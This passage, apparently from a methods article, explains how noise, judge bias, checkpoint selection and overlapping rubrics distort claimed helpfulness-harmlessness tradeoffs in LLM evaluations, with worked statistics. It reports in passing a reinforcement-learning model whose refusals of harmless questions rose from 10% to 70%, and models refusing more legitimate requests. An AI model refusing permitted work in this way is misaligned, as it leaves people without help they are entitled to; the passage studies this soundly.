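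A judge that favors a response tends to raise both of its scores. This halo makes false tradeoffs rarer but also hides real ones. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) found that judges give similar scores on different criteria even when a response is plainly weaker on some of them, and that scoring each criterion independently can help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate calls by default for this reason. Separate calls cost more, but a developer who wants to claim a tradeoff should use them.

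Counting refusals directly also helps. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges agreed fairly often about whether a response to a violence-related prompt was a refusal, but much less about whether responses were safe. If harmlessness rises and helpfulness falls but refusals stay the same, the developer needs an explanation for the tradeoff other than more refusals.

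A much stricter rule is to require the change in each score to differ significantly from zero. If the errors in the two scores are independent, two identical systems would show a significant rise in one score and a significant fall in the other only about once in 800 comparisons. If the errors have a correlation of −0.5, this would happen about once in 110.

Many researchers don't apply any such test. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark articles in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. A likely mistake is to test the safety gain but take the helpfulness loss at face value. Even if retraining makes an assistant safer without changing its helpfulness, its helpfulness score will fall about half the time from noise alone.

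### Choosing among checkpoints

Developers often compare many *checkpoints*, copies of a model saved during training. One checkpoint *dominates* another if it scores at least as well on both helpfulness and harmlessness and better on at least one. The checkpoints that no other checkpoint dominates form the *Pareto front*, and people often read its slope as the amount of helpfulness lost for each gain in harmlessness.

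The downward slope of a Pareto front can't be evidence of a tradeoff, because the front slopes downward whatever the data. If one checkpoint is both more helpful and safer than another, the other is left off the front.

Noise alone also puts several checkpoints on the front. Take ten identical checkpoints with independent errors and sort them by measured helpfulness. The k-th most helpful one is undominated if it has the highest harmlessness score among the top k, which has a probability of 1/k. The expected number of undominated checkpoints is therefore:

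$$1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{10} \approx 2.9$$

*Pareto points in growing dimensions* (Ilienko and Jin, 2026) describes how the expected number of checkpoints on the Pareto front grows. With two scores, it grows only with the logarithm of the number of checkpoints, so even with 100 identical checkpoints, only about five would be on the front. Adding scores has a much larger effect. If the developer also measured honesty, about five of the ten identical checkpoints would be on the front, and with seven independent scores, nearly all ten would be.

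Picking the top-scoring checkpoint on each axis exaggerates the gap between the two. Suppose eight checkpoints are equally good and each average score has a standard error of 0.05. The highest of the eight scores on either axis will be, on average, 1.42 standard errors, or about 0.07, above its true value. Seven times in eight, the "safest" and "most helpful" checkpoints will be different, and the gap between them will then average 0.08 on each axis, which is nearly all of the developer's result.

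Real checkpoints usually differ a little, so part of a lead may be genuine. If their true averages have a standard deviation of 0.05, the same as the measurement noise, reliability is 0.5 and about half of the winner's lead should remain in a fresh measurement.

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In simulations of laser experiments, *Quantum Control Experiments as a Testbed for Evolutionary Multi-Objective Algorithms* (2011) repeatedly measured a solution on the apparent front. The results scattered, and the front consisted of the luckiest measurements of many solutions. *Performance Metrics for Multi-Objective Optimisation Algorithms Under Noise* (2023) points out that noise can even lead people to choose an option that is worse on both objectives than one they rejected.

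The remedy is to score the chosen checkpoints again on new prompts. *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2022) describes re-evaluating every candidate on a separate test set, which gives an unbiased Pareto front. If that takes too many evaluations, *Adaptive Resampling with Bootstrap for Noisy Multi-Objective Optimization Problems* (2025) describes using each candidate's probability of being undominated to decide whether to measure it again.

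Dherin and colleagues tested on new prompts, and many of their improvements disappeared. One way of optimising the safety instruction produced 65 checkpoints that looked better than the original on both safety and helpfulness, but only 31 of them (48%) still did on the new prompts. If none of the 65 had really differed from the original, about a quarter should have looked better on both by chance. If all of them had reduced compliance with harmful requests without changing needless refusals, about half should have. The count alone is therefore little evidence that this method improved both.

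Two other methods did better, with 10 of 11 checkpoints passing for each. Those ten passes are not independent, because the researchers compared every checkpoint with the same measurement of the original instruction, and some checkpoints may be similar because they came from the same training run. If the original happened to score badly on the new prompts, every checkpoint would look better by comparison.

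The strongest checkpoint from one of these methods cut compliance with harmful requests by 3.9 points (95% interval 1.0 to 6.7) and needless refusals by 4.0 (1.1 to 7.0). The intervals come from five repeats on the same 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, so they leave out variation between prompts. The researchers also seem to have chosen this checkpoint using the same test results, which would exaggerate its lead again. A third set of prompts would give a fairer estimate.

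### Scoring helpfulness only on safe responses

An unsafe response can be very helpful to someone who wants to cause harm. Some evaluators therefore average helpfulness over safe responses only. But a change in safety then changes which responses the average includes.

Suppose the old version gives 1,000 responses, of which 900 are safe and average 3.5 for helpfulness. The new version gives the same 900 responses and replaces the 100 unsafe ones with cautious, safe answers that score 2. Its average is:

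$$\frac{900 \times 3.5 + 100 \times 2}{1000} = 3.35$$

Helpfulness appears to fall by 0.15, although every response that counted before is unchanged. Conversely, a version's average helpfulness rises if it becomes unsafe on prompts where it used to give unhelpful answers.

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) used this kind of average at OpenAI in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. They compared two models that differed only in their safety training. They trained one to comply or refuse depending on the request, and the other to give as much help as the safety policy allows, which is called *safe completion*. A language model graded four responses from each model to each of about 9,000 ChatGPT prompts, and scored the safe ones from 1 to 4 for helpfulness. On malicious prompts, the safe-completion model scored more than one point higher for helpfulness, with similar safety.

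The choice of responses can't explain a gain that large unless unsafe responses were common. Suppose each model was safe on 90% of malicious prompts and they never failed on the same prompt. Both models' averages would then include the same 80% of prompts, and each would include another 10% that the other left out. Even if one model scored 4 on all of its extra prompts and the other scored 1, the averages would differ by only a third of a point.

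The small gain on dual-use prompts, where the user's intent is unclear, is harder to interpret. The safe-completion model was also safer on these prompts, so its average included responses to prompts where the other model responded unsafely. Those extra responses could have produced the gain or hidden a larger one. Comparing helpfulness only on prompts where both models were safe would avoid this problem. The researchers could also report the share of all responses that were both safe and helpful.

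Human reviewers' judgments support the main result. The reviewers compared the two models on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, apparently with unsafe responses included. They found the safe-completion model more helpful 53% of the time and the other model more helpful 30% of the time, a gap of 23 points with a margin of error of about 4 points. They also rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, compared with 87% of the other model's.

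Some of the helpfulness gain on malicious prompts comes from the definition of helpfulness. A flat refusal scores 1, general safety advice scores 2, and concrete, appropriate alternatives score 3. A model can therefore raise its score by adding advice or alternatives to its refusals. That seems reasonable to reward, but a user who wanted the harmful information would not call the new response more helpful. If helpfulness meant only doing what the user asked, safety and helpfulness would conflict on these prompts by definition.

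The same problem affects averages over *unsafe* responses. Among unsafe answers to biology prompts, 14.7% of those from GPT-5 Thinking carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% for the older o3. A share like this can fall even if the number of serious failures doesn't. If a model has 20 severe failures and 30 mild ones, 40% are severe, and adding 50 more mild failures lowers that to 20%. GPT-5 Thinking was also safer overall on these prompts, so extra mild failures probably don't explain its lower share. Human reviewers, who rated all responses to a broader set of prompts, found half as many clearly unsafe responses from GPT-5 Thinking as from o3.

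### Rubrics that overlap

Two rubrics can also create a tradeoff by scoring the same feature in opposite directions. Suppose retraining adds a safety warning to 80 of the developer's 400 responses. For each warning, the judge on average adds half a point for harmlessness and subtracts half a point for helpfulness because the response is less direct. Average harmlessness rises by 80 × 0.5/400, or 0.1, and average helpfulness falls by 0.1. These changes match the developer's result exactly, but users may be no safer and may not mind the warnings.

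The warnings are a real change and the judge scores them consistently, so testing more prompts wouldn't help. The developer should read the responses whose helpfulness and harmlessness scores moved in opposite directions, and ask users whether the change made those responses less useful.

Overlapping rubrics can also hide a tradeoff. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, found such an overlap in ToolEmu, a test in which language models use simulated tools to carry out 144 tasks. The original helpfulness rubric essentially measured whether the model had completed the task safely. An unsafe model would have lost points on both helpfulness and safety, so Plaut removed the references to safety from the helpfulness rubric.

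### A correlation across many systems

With many systems, researchers can check whether the safer ones tend to be less helpful. Independent noise works against them here. If $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real correlation between the two qualities across systems, the correlation between the measured scores will be about:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}_{\text{help}} \times \text{reliability}_{\text{harm}}}$$

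Independent noise in the two scores makes a real tradeoff look weaker. With a true correlation of −0.8 and reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, the observed correlation is only about −0.52. If the true correlation is zero, the observed correlation is also zero on average, but it can be strongly negative by chance when there are few systems. With five systems, it is −0.5 or lower about one time in five. Correlated errors can produce a false tradeoff among any number of systems.

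One ToolEmu task in Plaut's study asks for an increase in a patient's medication without giving the new dose. A safer model asks for the dose instead of guessing. Plaut trained four small open models in ten ways each, on safety, on helpfulness, on one after the other, or on both together. Across the 40 resulting models, those that gained more safety tended to lose more helpfulness. A straight line could predict 77% of the variation in one change from the other (R² = 0.77).

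In Plaut's published scores, training that included safety raised safety by 0.80 on average and lowered helpfulness by 0.56. Ordinary noise can't explain changes this large. Each model's average combines 432 ratings, and on ToolEmu's scale of 0 to 3 their standard deviation can't exceed 1.5, so the standard error would be at most 0.07 if the ratings were independent. Grouping among the ratings would increase the error, but not nearly enough to account for these changes.

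Plaut also checked whether the rubrics were forcing the safety and helpfulness scores apart. The R² between the two was only 0.01 in the training data, which consisted of records of models attempting the tasks. This suggests that the rubrics don't push the scores apart in general, but the evidence is weak because the records came from 27 models of very different ability. The stronger models may do better on both scores, which could cancel out a real conflict. The rubrics do separate the scores for a total refusal, which typically gets 3 for safety and 0 for helpfulness.

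To prevent models from learning one judge's quirks, Plaut used Qwen 3 32B and GPT-5 mini as judges and tested each model with the judge that had not scored its training data. The two halves of the study agree that safety improved, but they disagree about what it cost. This table averages the eight ways of training that included safety:

| Original model | Safety, scored by Qwen 3 | Helpfulness, scored by Qwen 3 | Safety, scored by GPT-5 mini | Helpfulness, scored by GPT-5 mini |
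|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +1.02 | −1.27 | +1.08 | −0.72 |
| NeMo 12B | +0.82 | −0.57 | +0.69 | −0.28 |
| Phi 4 | +0.88 | −0.90 | +0.76 | −0.08 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +0.71 | −0.52 | +0.47 | −0.11 |
| Average | +0.86 | −0.82 | +0.75 | −0.30 |

For each point of safety gained, models lost an average of 0.56 points of helpfulness, but the loss varied widely, from about 0.95 in one half of the study to 0.40 in the other. Phi 4 lost almost nothing when GPT-5 mini was the judge. Plaut changed the judge and the training data together, so either could explain these differences.

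The R² of 0.77 also depends heavily on two contrasts. Training on helpfulness alone changed both scores much less than the other methods did, and Llama changed much more than the other models. Leaving out the helpfulness-only training and removing the average differences between the four original models lowers the R² to about 0.3. Part of that drop is probably noise, since the remaining differences are small. Even so, the 0.77 is a poor basis for predicting how much helpfulness a model would lose under one form of safety training compared with another.

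The tradeoff may also be specific to this way of training small models. GPT-5.1 scored at least 2.19 on both axes with both judges, so a model can do well on both. Plaut does not settle on a cause, but notes that there was much less data for training on both aims together. Five of the 40 models beat their originals on both axes, but by no more than 0.16 points.

### When "no tradeoff" is the mistake

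Researchers can also miss a real loss of helpfulness. Dherin and colleagues picked an overall winner among their readable instructions. It cut compliance with harmful requests by 3.0 points, and they described its effect on needless refusals as neutral. Needless refusals fell by an estimated 0.8 points, but the 95% interval ran from a fall of 9.6 points to a rise of 7.9. A rise of 7.9 points would take needless refusals from about 20% to more than 27%, a larger change than the safety gain. The data therefore don't show whether this instruction made needless refusals more common.

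In *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (Liang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), the problem is the description of the results. The researchers trained separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness, then combined the changes that training had made to their weights. They report better helpfulness and "comparable" harmlessness. These are the differences in GPT-4o's scores between their method and Reward Soup, an existing alternative:

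| Base model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | +0.09 | −0.75 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.28 | −0.56 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.07 | −1.34 |

In every row, the harmlessness loss is at least twice the helpfulness gain. The paper gives no error bars for these scores, but each average covers about 900 prompts. Even if individual scores had a standard deviation of 3 points, the standard error of a difference between two averages would be about 0.14. All three losses would be at least four standard errors, while two of the three gains would be less than one standard error.

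People's rankings favoured the new method much more clearly on helpfulness, with a win rate of 78% against 38% for Reward Soup. On harmlessness, its win rate was 52% against Reward Soup's 59%. The new method's Llama 3.1 8B model also refused fewer harmless questions, 10% against 19%. This looks like an ordinary tradeoff that many developers might accept.

An automatic score can also completely fail to reflect a drawback. When Liang and colleagues tried a reinforcement learning version of their method on Llama 3.1 8B, a scoring model's average rose from 2.00 to 2.47 for helpfulness and from 3.25 to 5.93 for harmlessness, so those scores showed no tradeoff. But the model's refusal rate on harmless questions rose from 10% to 70%, and the researchers call this version over-conservative.

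### A test for both scores together

A developer can test both differences at once. Let $z_H$ and $z_S$ be the differences in helpfulness and harmlessness, each divided by its standard error, and let r be the correlation between their errors. Then calculate:

$$T = \frac{z_H^2 - 2r\,z_H z_S + z_S^2}{1 - r^2}$$

In large samples, the *joint 95% region* for the two true differences is an ellipse around the measured differences. It excludes "no change on either score" if T is above 5.99.

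If both the developer's differences have a standard error of 0.06, $z_H$ is −1.67 and $z_S$ is +1.67. If the errors are independent, T is 5.6, just short of the threshold. T falls to 3.7 if the errors have a correlation of −0.5, which chance refusals could produce, and rises to 7.5 if a halo effect gives them a correlation of +0.26. Opposite movements are stronger evidence of a real change when noise tends to move the two scores together.

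If the developer used the same prompts for both scores, they can estimate r from the prompt-by-prompt differences. But that estimate leaves out the system-by-judge interaction, which could create a false tradeoff if, for example, a judge scores a terse style as reluctance.

A T above 5.99 shows that at least one score changed. To claim a tradeoff, the developer also needs the 95% interval for one difference to lie entirely above zero and the other entirely below. Here the intervals run from −0.22 to +0.02 for helpfulness and from −0.02 to +0.22 for harmlessness, so both include zero.

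The developer can check the assumptions behind this with null comparisons, by sampling the old version five times, comparing every pair of samples, and counting how often the two scores move apart by at least 0.1. The ten pairs share samples, so the result is only a rough estimate.

A developer who wants to claim that a *training method* reduces helpfulness should train several models with it, because two training runs can produce different models. Liang and colleagues repeated their training three times and measured how similar the resulting weight changes were, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. Their usual method scored above 0.99 for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The reinforcement-learning version scored 0.26 and 0.21, so a tradeoff seen in one run might not appear in the next.

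If the developer picked the new version from several checkpoints, the test needs prompts that played no part in the choice. The developer should also set a margin for each score in advance, as in an equivalence test. For a version meant to be safer, the possible conclusions include:

| Interval for the harmlessness gain | Interval for the helpfulness change | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely above its margin | Entirely below the allowed loss | A tradeoff that matters |
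| Entirely above its margin | Entirely above the allowed loss | Safer, with no important loss of helpfulness |
| Entirely above its margin | Includes the allowed loss | Safer, at an unknown cost |
| Includes its margin | Any | No important safety gain shown |

The two margins don't have to be equal, and the one for harmlessness can be a limit on severe failures.

Showing that two scores changed also takes more data than showing that one did. If each test has an 80% chance of detecting its change and the errors are independent, the chance that both succeed is 64%. To have an 80% chance of detecting both a 0.1 fall in helpfulness and a 0.1 rise in harmlessness, the developer would need about 1,480 prompts, compared with 1,130 for either change alone.

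## What published comparisons report, and one shift worked through

To apply any of these tests to someone else's result, a reader needs to know at least the number of prompts, some measure of spread and which model was the judge. Many papers leave out at least one of these.

### What papers disclose

Anand audited papers that use an LLM judge to compare systems. Anand fixed five search queries before reading any paper, and these found 628 preprints from 2024 to 2026. Anand then sampled 320 of them and had a language model answer questions about what each one disclosed. For each question, the model had to quote the passage containing the answer or record "not stated". It processed 312 preprints successfully and found 227 that reported a judged comparison.

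| What the paper states | Share of the 227 papers |
|---|---|
| Which model was the judge | 91.2% |
| Number of items | 70.0% |
| Any uncertainty (an interval, a standard deviation or a significance test) | 45.8% |
| The judge's exact version | 38.8% |
| Whether the authors repeated the evaluation | 19.8% |
| A control for the order of responses | 15.9% |

A person then checked 30 of the papers without seeing the model's answers. The person and the model agreed 88% of the time overall, and disagreed on only one paper about whether the authors had repeated the evaluation. They agreed much less on whether a paper gave the judge's version. The person counted 73% of papers as giving it and the model counted 53%, because the person accepted looser descriptions.

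The 19.8% is probably too high, since it includes papers that ran the judge twice only to swap the order of the responses. The 15.9% looks worse than it is, because some papers scored each response separately and had no order to control.

Papers that give an error bar may still leave out most of the error. Messing surveyed ten benchmarks and found that none separated out the variation from prompt wording, temperature or interactions between sources of error. AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena publish intervals, but these account only for the choice of items. In Messing's own analyses of safety and political ideology, the ordinary standard error was 53–70% smaller than one that included the judges and their instructions, so the full error bars would be about two to three times as wide.

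### How large the published improvements are

Anand also collected the main improvement each paper claimed, and found 157 usable figures. Sixty were pointwise scores that Anand could convert to a 0–5 scale, and 53 were win rates. Anand left out the other 44 because their scales had no clear conversion. The median pointwise improvement was 0.28 points. A quarter were 0.13 or less, and a quarter were 0.63 or more.

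Only MT-Bench appeared often enough for Anand to compare improvements with noise measured on the same benchmark. The 17 improvements reported on it had a median of 0.17 points, and all were below the minimum detectable difference (MDD) of 0.54 for one judge and the full 80 questions. Nine of the papers reported how many questions they used, and using those numbers changed none of the results.

The 0.54 is high for a present-day evaluation because it comes from Anand's full nine-judge panel. With only the six current judges, the published variances imply an MDD of roughly 0.39, if the other sources of error stay the same. The threshold is lower still, about 0.25, for a claim that only one particular judge scores a system higher. The median improvement is 0.17, so at least nine of the 17 are below even that threshold. They could all be real improvements, but they are too small for one evaluation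 of this kind to distinguish from noise.

Anand's comparison for all 60 improvements is weaker. Between 60% and 73% of them fall below the MDD, depending on whether Anand uses the figure for AlpacaEval 2 (0.41) or Arena-Hard (0.61). Anand treats this share as an upper bound for three reasons:

- Most of the 60 improvements come from one-off tests whose noise Anand never measured.
- Papers usually use more than the 30 items in Anand's main comparison, which lowers the MDD.
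- Anand used a generic rubric, and a benchmark's own instructions would probably separate systems better.

Only the last of these clearly lowers the 60–73%. A one-off test could easily be noisier than the benchmarks Anand measured, and the 0.41 and 0.61 were already calculated assuming the full 805 and 500 items. The nine-judge panel is a better reason to expect a lower share. The 60–73% is therefore probably an upper bound, and the true share could be well below 60%.

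The 53 win-rate improvements had a median of 7.0 percentage points. Of these, 37 fell below Anand's pairwise MDD with one judge, and 27 did with two. That MDD is uncertain, but position bias is a more definite problem. With the 8.6-point bias Anand measured, a paper that always put its own system first could gain more than the median improvement from order alone.

Anand also asked whether papers that disclose more make more reliable claims. Of the 35 pointwise improvements from papers that named the judge and the number of items, 40% exceeded the MT-Bench MDD, compared with 24% of the other 25. Anand considers this 16-point difference trustworthy, but the sample is small and the difference's 95% interval, −7 to +39 percentage points, includes zero.

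### What laboratories report

AI companies also publish comparisons in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The main safety measure in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is the safe-completion rate, the share of test conversations in which the model does not violate OpenAI's policies. OpenAI plots this rate against helpfulness on legitimate requests and calls Astra a "Pareto improvement" on GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5, meaning it is better on at least one of the two measures and worse on neither.

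A claim of improvement without a tradeoff needs much the same evidence as a claim of a tradeoff. One interval has to show a gain, and another has to rule out an important loss. The choice of grader also matters. In the card's section on model safety, OpenAI doesn't name the grader's version or say how many times it ran each test.

OpenAI warns that results vary somewhat between runs, and that its graders, policies and test sets change over time. Scores from earlier cards are therefore not generally comparable with the new ones, and OpenAI gives results for older models alongside Astra's. Some of those results may come from later versions of the older models than the ones OpenAI launched.

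OpenAI says it gives 95% intervals for one group of tests, which use a fixed set of *jailbreaks* (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). But it points out that other models wrote these prompts specifically to defeat earlier GPT models, so the earlier models were likely to do worse. The intervals cover only chance variation, so they can't correct for this choice of prompts.

Elsewhere, OpenAI describes a drop in Astra's score on hateful image requests as not statistically significant. Readers would learn more from the largest drop consistent with the data. Nineteen days after publishing the card, OpenAI also corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of health advice, because it had misconfigured the evaluation, a kind of mistake that error bars don't account for.

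In its summary for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic writes that the model performs "comparably" to Opus 4.8 on tests of harmlessness and related areas. Taken alone, "comparably" could mean that the difference was smaller than a margin set in advance, or only that the tests found no clear difference. Anthropic describes the safety results for Claude Mythos 5.1 as "mixed" compared with Mythos 5.

The summary for Claude Sonnet 5 is more specific. Anthropic reports that, on cybersecurity requests in Claude Code, a coding tool, Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refuses more legitimate ones. Separate refusal rates for the two kinds of request are easier to interpret than two average scores because they show which kind of mistake became more common.

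### One shift, worked through

In this invented example, a developer retrains an assistant and gives both versions the same 400 prompts. A judge scores the responses for helpfulness from 0 to 5, and the new version's average is 0.12 lower. The prompt-by-prompt differences have a standard deviation of 1.0. The developer also gives each version 2,000 prompts meant to provoke harmful responses. The old version breaks the safety policy 24 times and the new one 16 times.

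The standard error of the helpfulness difference is 1.0/√400, or 0.05. The 95% interval runs from −0.22 to −0.02 and the p-value is 0.016. Violations are down by a third. The developer is tempted by this headline:

> Retraining cuts safety violations by a third, at a small but significant cost in helpfulness.

Violations fell by only eight in 2,000 responses, from 1.2% to 0.8%. The 95% interval for this change of −0.4 percentage points is about −1.0 to +0.2. In relative terms, the data are consistent with anything from a fall of almost two thirds to a rise of a quarter.

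The helpfulness interval covers only this judge's scores. The headline is about helpfulness in general, so the error bar has to include disagreement between judges about the two versions:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{SD}_d^2}{n_i} + \frac{2\sigma_{sj}^2}{n_j}}$$

Here $\text{SD}_d$ is the standard deviation of the prompt-by-prompt differences, $\sigma_{sj}$ is the standard deviation of the system-by-judge interaction, and $n_i$ and $n_j$ are the numbers of prompts and judges. The first term does not depend on the number of judges. This is slightly cautious, because extra judges also average out some of the noise on each prompt.

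The developer hasn't measured the interaction and assumes 0.15. This is near the lowest value in Anand's main analysis, where even unlimited items left an MDD of at least 0.40 for a single judge, which implies an interaction of about 0.14. With one judge, the standard error becomes:

$$\sqrt{0.0025 + 0.045} = 0.22$$

The developer then has five more judges score all the responses. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the six judges' average difference is also −0.12. The standard error is now:

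$$\sqrt{0.0025 + 0.0075} = 0.10$$

| What the developer claims | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| This judge scores the new version lower | −0.12 | −0.22 to −0.02 |
| Judges in general score it lower, based on one judge | −0.12 | −0.55 to +0.31 |
| Judges in general score it lower, based on six judges | −0.12 | −0.32 to +0.08 |
| The new version breaks the safety policy less often | −0.4 percentage points | −1.0 to +0.2 |

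Suppose the developer set the minimal important difference (MID) for the average at 0.25 points before the evaluation. With six judges, the 90% interval runs from −0.28 to +0.04. Because the interval extends below −0.25, the new version narrowly fails an equivalence test. The developer therefore can't rule out an important loss of helpfulness, even though the data don't establish that there was any loss.

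The developer could defend this instead:

> Six judges scored the new version 0.12 points lower on average for helpfulness (95% interval −0.32 to +0.08), and it broke the safety policy 8 fewer times in 2,000 prompts (−1.0 to +0.2 percentage points). We can't tell whether helpfulness or safety changed, and we can't rule out a loss of helpfulness large enough to matter.

That statement lets the reader see what is still unknown. The developer can also truthfully report that the original judge gave the new version lower scores, as long as they state in the same sentence that the result is for one judge.

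### Data that would change the verdict

If the developer used 4,000 prompts instead of 400, with six judges and the same average difference, the 90% interval would still run from −0.26 to +0.02. Even with unlimited prompts, the lower end would stay just below −0.25 if there were only six judges.

More judges would help more. Still assuming an interaction of 0.15 and an average difference of −0.12:

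| Judges | Prompts | 90% interval | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 400 | −0.28 to +0.04 | −0.32 to +0.08 | Undetermined |
| 6 | 4,000 | −0.26 to +0.02 | −0.29 to +0.05 | Undetermined |
| 13 | 400 | −0.25 to +0.01 | −0.27 to +0.03 | No important loss, by a narrow margin |
| 13 | 4,000 | −0.22 to −0.02 | −0.24 to −0.00 | A real loss, smaller than the MID |

Adding more prompts helps again once there are enough judges. With only 400 prompts, it would take 37 judges to show that helpfulness had fallen at all.

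Anand used the MT-Bench variances to work out how to divide a fixed number of judge calls among items, judges and repeat scores. With 360 calls per system, error was lowest with 60 items and six judges, and with 1,080 calls it was lowest with 108 items and ten judges. At every total Anand tried, it was best to have each judge score each response only once. A developer who has one judge score everything three times is therefore using calls that could have gone to other judges.

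The 13 judges would have to be different models. In Anand's panel, two copies of the same model disagreed only 1.4–5.0% as much as different current models did. Different models can also be too similar if they come from the same family. Among five open models, judges from different families disagreed about 2.2 times as much as judges from the same family, after Anand adjusted for how widely each judge spread its scores. Thirteen judges from one company would probably make the interval too narrow.

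The interval from −1.0 to +0.2 for violations is calculated as if the two sets of 2,000 responses were unrelated. If both versions answered the same prompts, the developer can count how many prompts went from a violation to a safe response and how many went the other way. Those counts would be the most useful extra evidence about violations, and the developer may already have the data for them.

Suppose all 16 of the new version's violations were on prompts where the old version had also failed. Then eight prompts improved and none got worse. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven, in either direction, once in 128 times. If only eight of the failures overlapped, the totals would still be 24 and 16, but 16 prompts would have improved and eight got worse, which would happen by chance about 15% of the time. The fall is significant at the 5% level only if at least 14 of the 16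 failures overlap.

If the overlap doesn't settle the question, the developer needs many more prompts. Detecting a fall from 1.2% to 0.8% with 80% probability takes about 9,700 responses from each version when the two sets are unrelated. Before collecting them, someone should read the 40 responses that the judge marked as violations. If five of the old version's 24 are false alarms and all 16 of the new version's are real, the difference shrinks from eight violations to three.

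### If judges agree about the two versions

The helpfulness result depends mostly on the assumed interaction of 0.15, which may be too high for two versions of one assistant. The developer can check that value against the six judges' separate results.

Here are two invented sets of differences, both averaging −0.12:

- Widely spread: −0.41, −0.29, −0.12, −0.08, +0.02, +0.16
- Close together: −0.24, −0.17, −0.12, −0.10, −0.06, −0.03

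The spread in the wide set is typical of an interaction of 0.15. Two of the six judges prefer the new version, so a developer who started with one of them would have reported a gain. In the close set, all six judges prefer the old version, and the spread is typical of an interaction of about 0.05. Some of that spread is noise in the judges' individual scores.

A smaller interaction changes the conclusion from the same 400 prompts:

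| Interaction | One judge, 95% interval | Six judges, 95% interval | Six judges, 90% interval | Conclusion with six judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | −0.55 to +0.31 | −0.32 to +0.08 | −0.28 to +0.04 | Undetermined |
| 0.08 | −0.36 to +0.12 | −0.25 to +0.01 | −0.23 to −0.01 | No important loss |
| 0.05 | −0.29 to +0.05 | −0.23 to −0.01 | −0.21 to −0.03 | A real loss, smaller than the MID |
| 0 | −0.22 to −0.02 | −0.22 to −0.02 | −0.20 to −0.04 | A real loss, smaller than the MID |

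With an interaction of 0.05, one judge still isn't enough, but six are enough to show that helpfulness fell and that the fall was smaller than the MID. The developer shouldn't just pick the row with the best conclusion, because with only six judges, the true interaction could be above 0.10 even if the estimate is 0.05.

Even the bottom row would support only half of the original headline. It shows a small loss of helpfulness, but the safety gain is as uncertain as before, so the developer still couldn't call the result a tradeoff.

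### What a report should state

*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) proposes 45 questions for anyone who uses an LLM judge. They cover the judge's version, access date, settings and prompt structure, and how the evaluator tested its reliability. They also cover whether the evaluator changed the criteria while tuning the judge, which readers could not otherwise know. A report on small shifts also needs to give the error in the difference between two systems and the smallest difference that would matter, but none of the questions covers either directly.

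A report of a small shift in helpfulness or harmlessness should state:

- the exact version of each system and judge, the date of access, the judge's settings and its full instructions
- how many prompts there were, where they came from, whether they came in groups, and whether both versions answered the same ones
- how many responses each version gave to each prompt, how often each judge scored them, and whether caching was off (Anand's first attempt at repeat scoring got saved replies 99.8% of the time)
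- the difference and its interval, with the sources of error that the interval includes
- each judge's result separately, and the set of judges to which the claim applies
- the smallest difference that would matter, who chose it, and whether they chose it before seeing the results
- counts of severe failures and of needless refusals, as well as the average scores
- the average length of each version's responses, since length explained 13–17% of the variance between systems on the public benchmarks Anand tested
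- how many versions the developer tried, and whether the reported scores come from prompts that played no part in choosing between them
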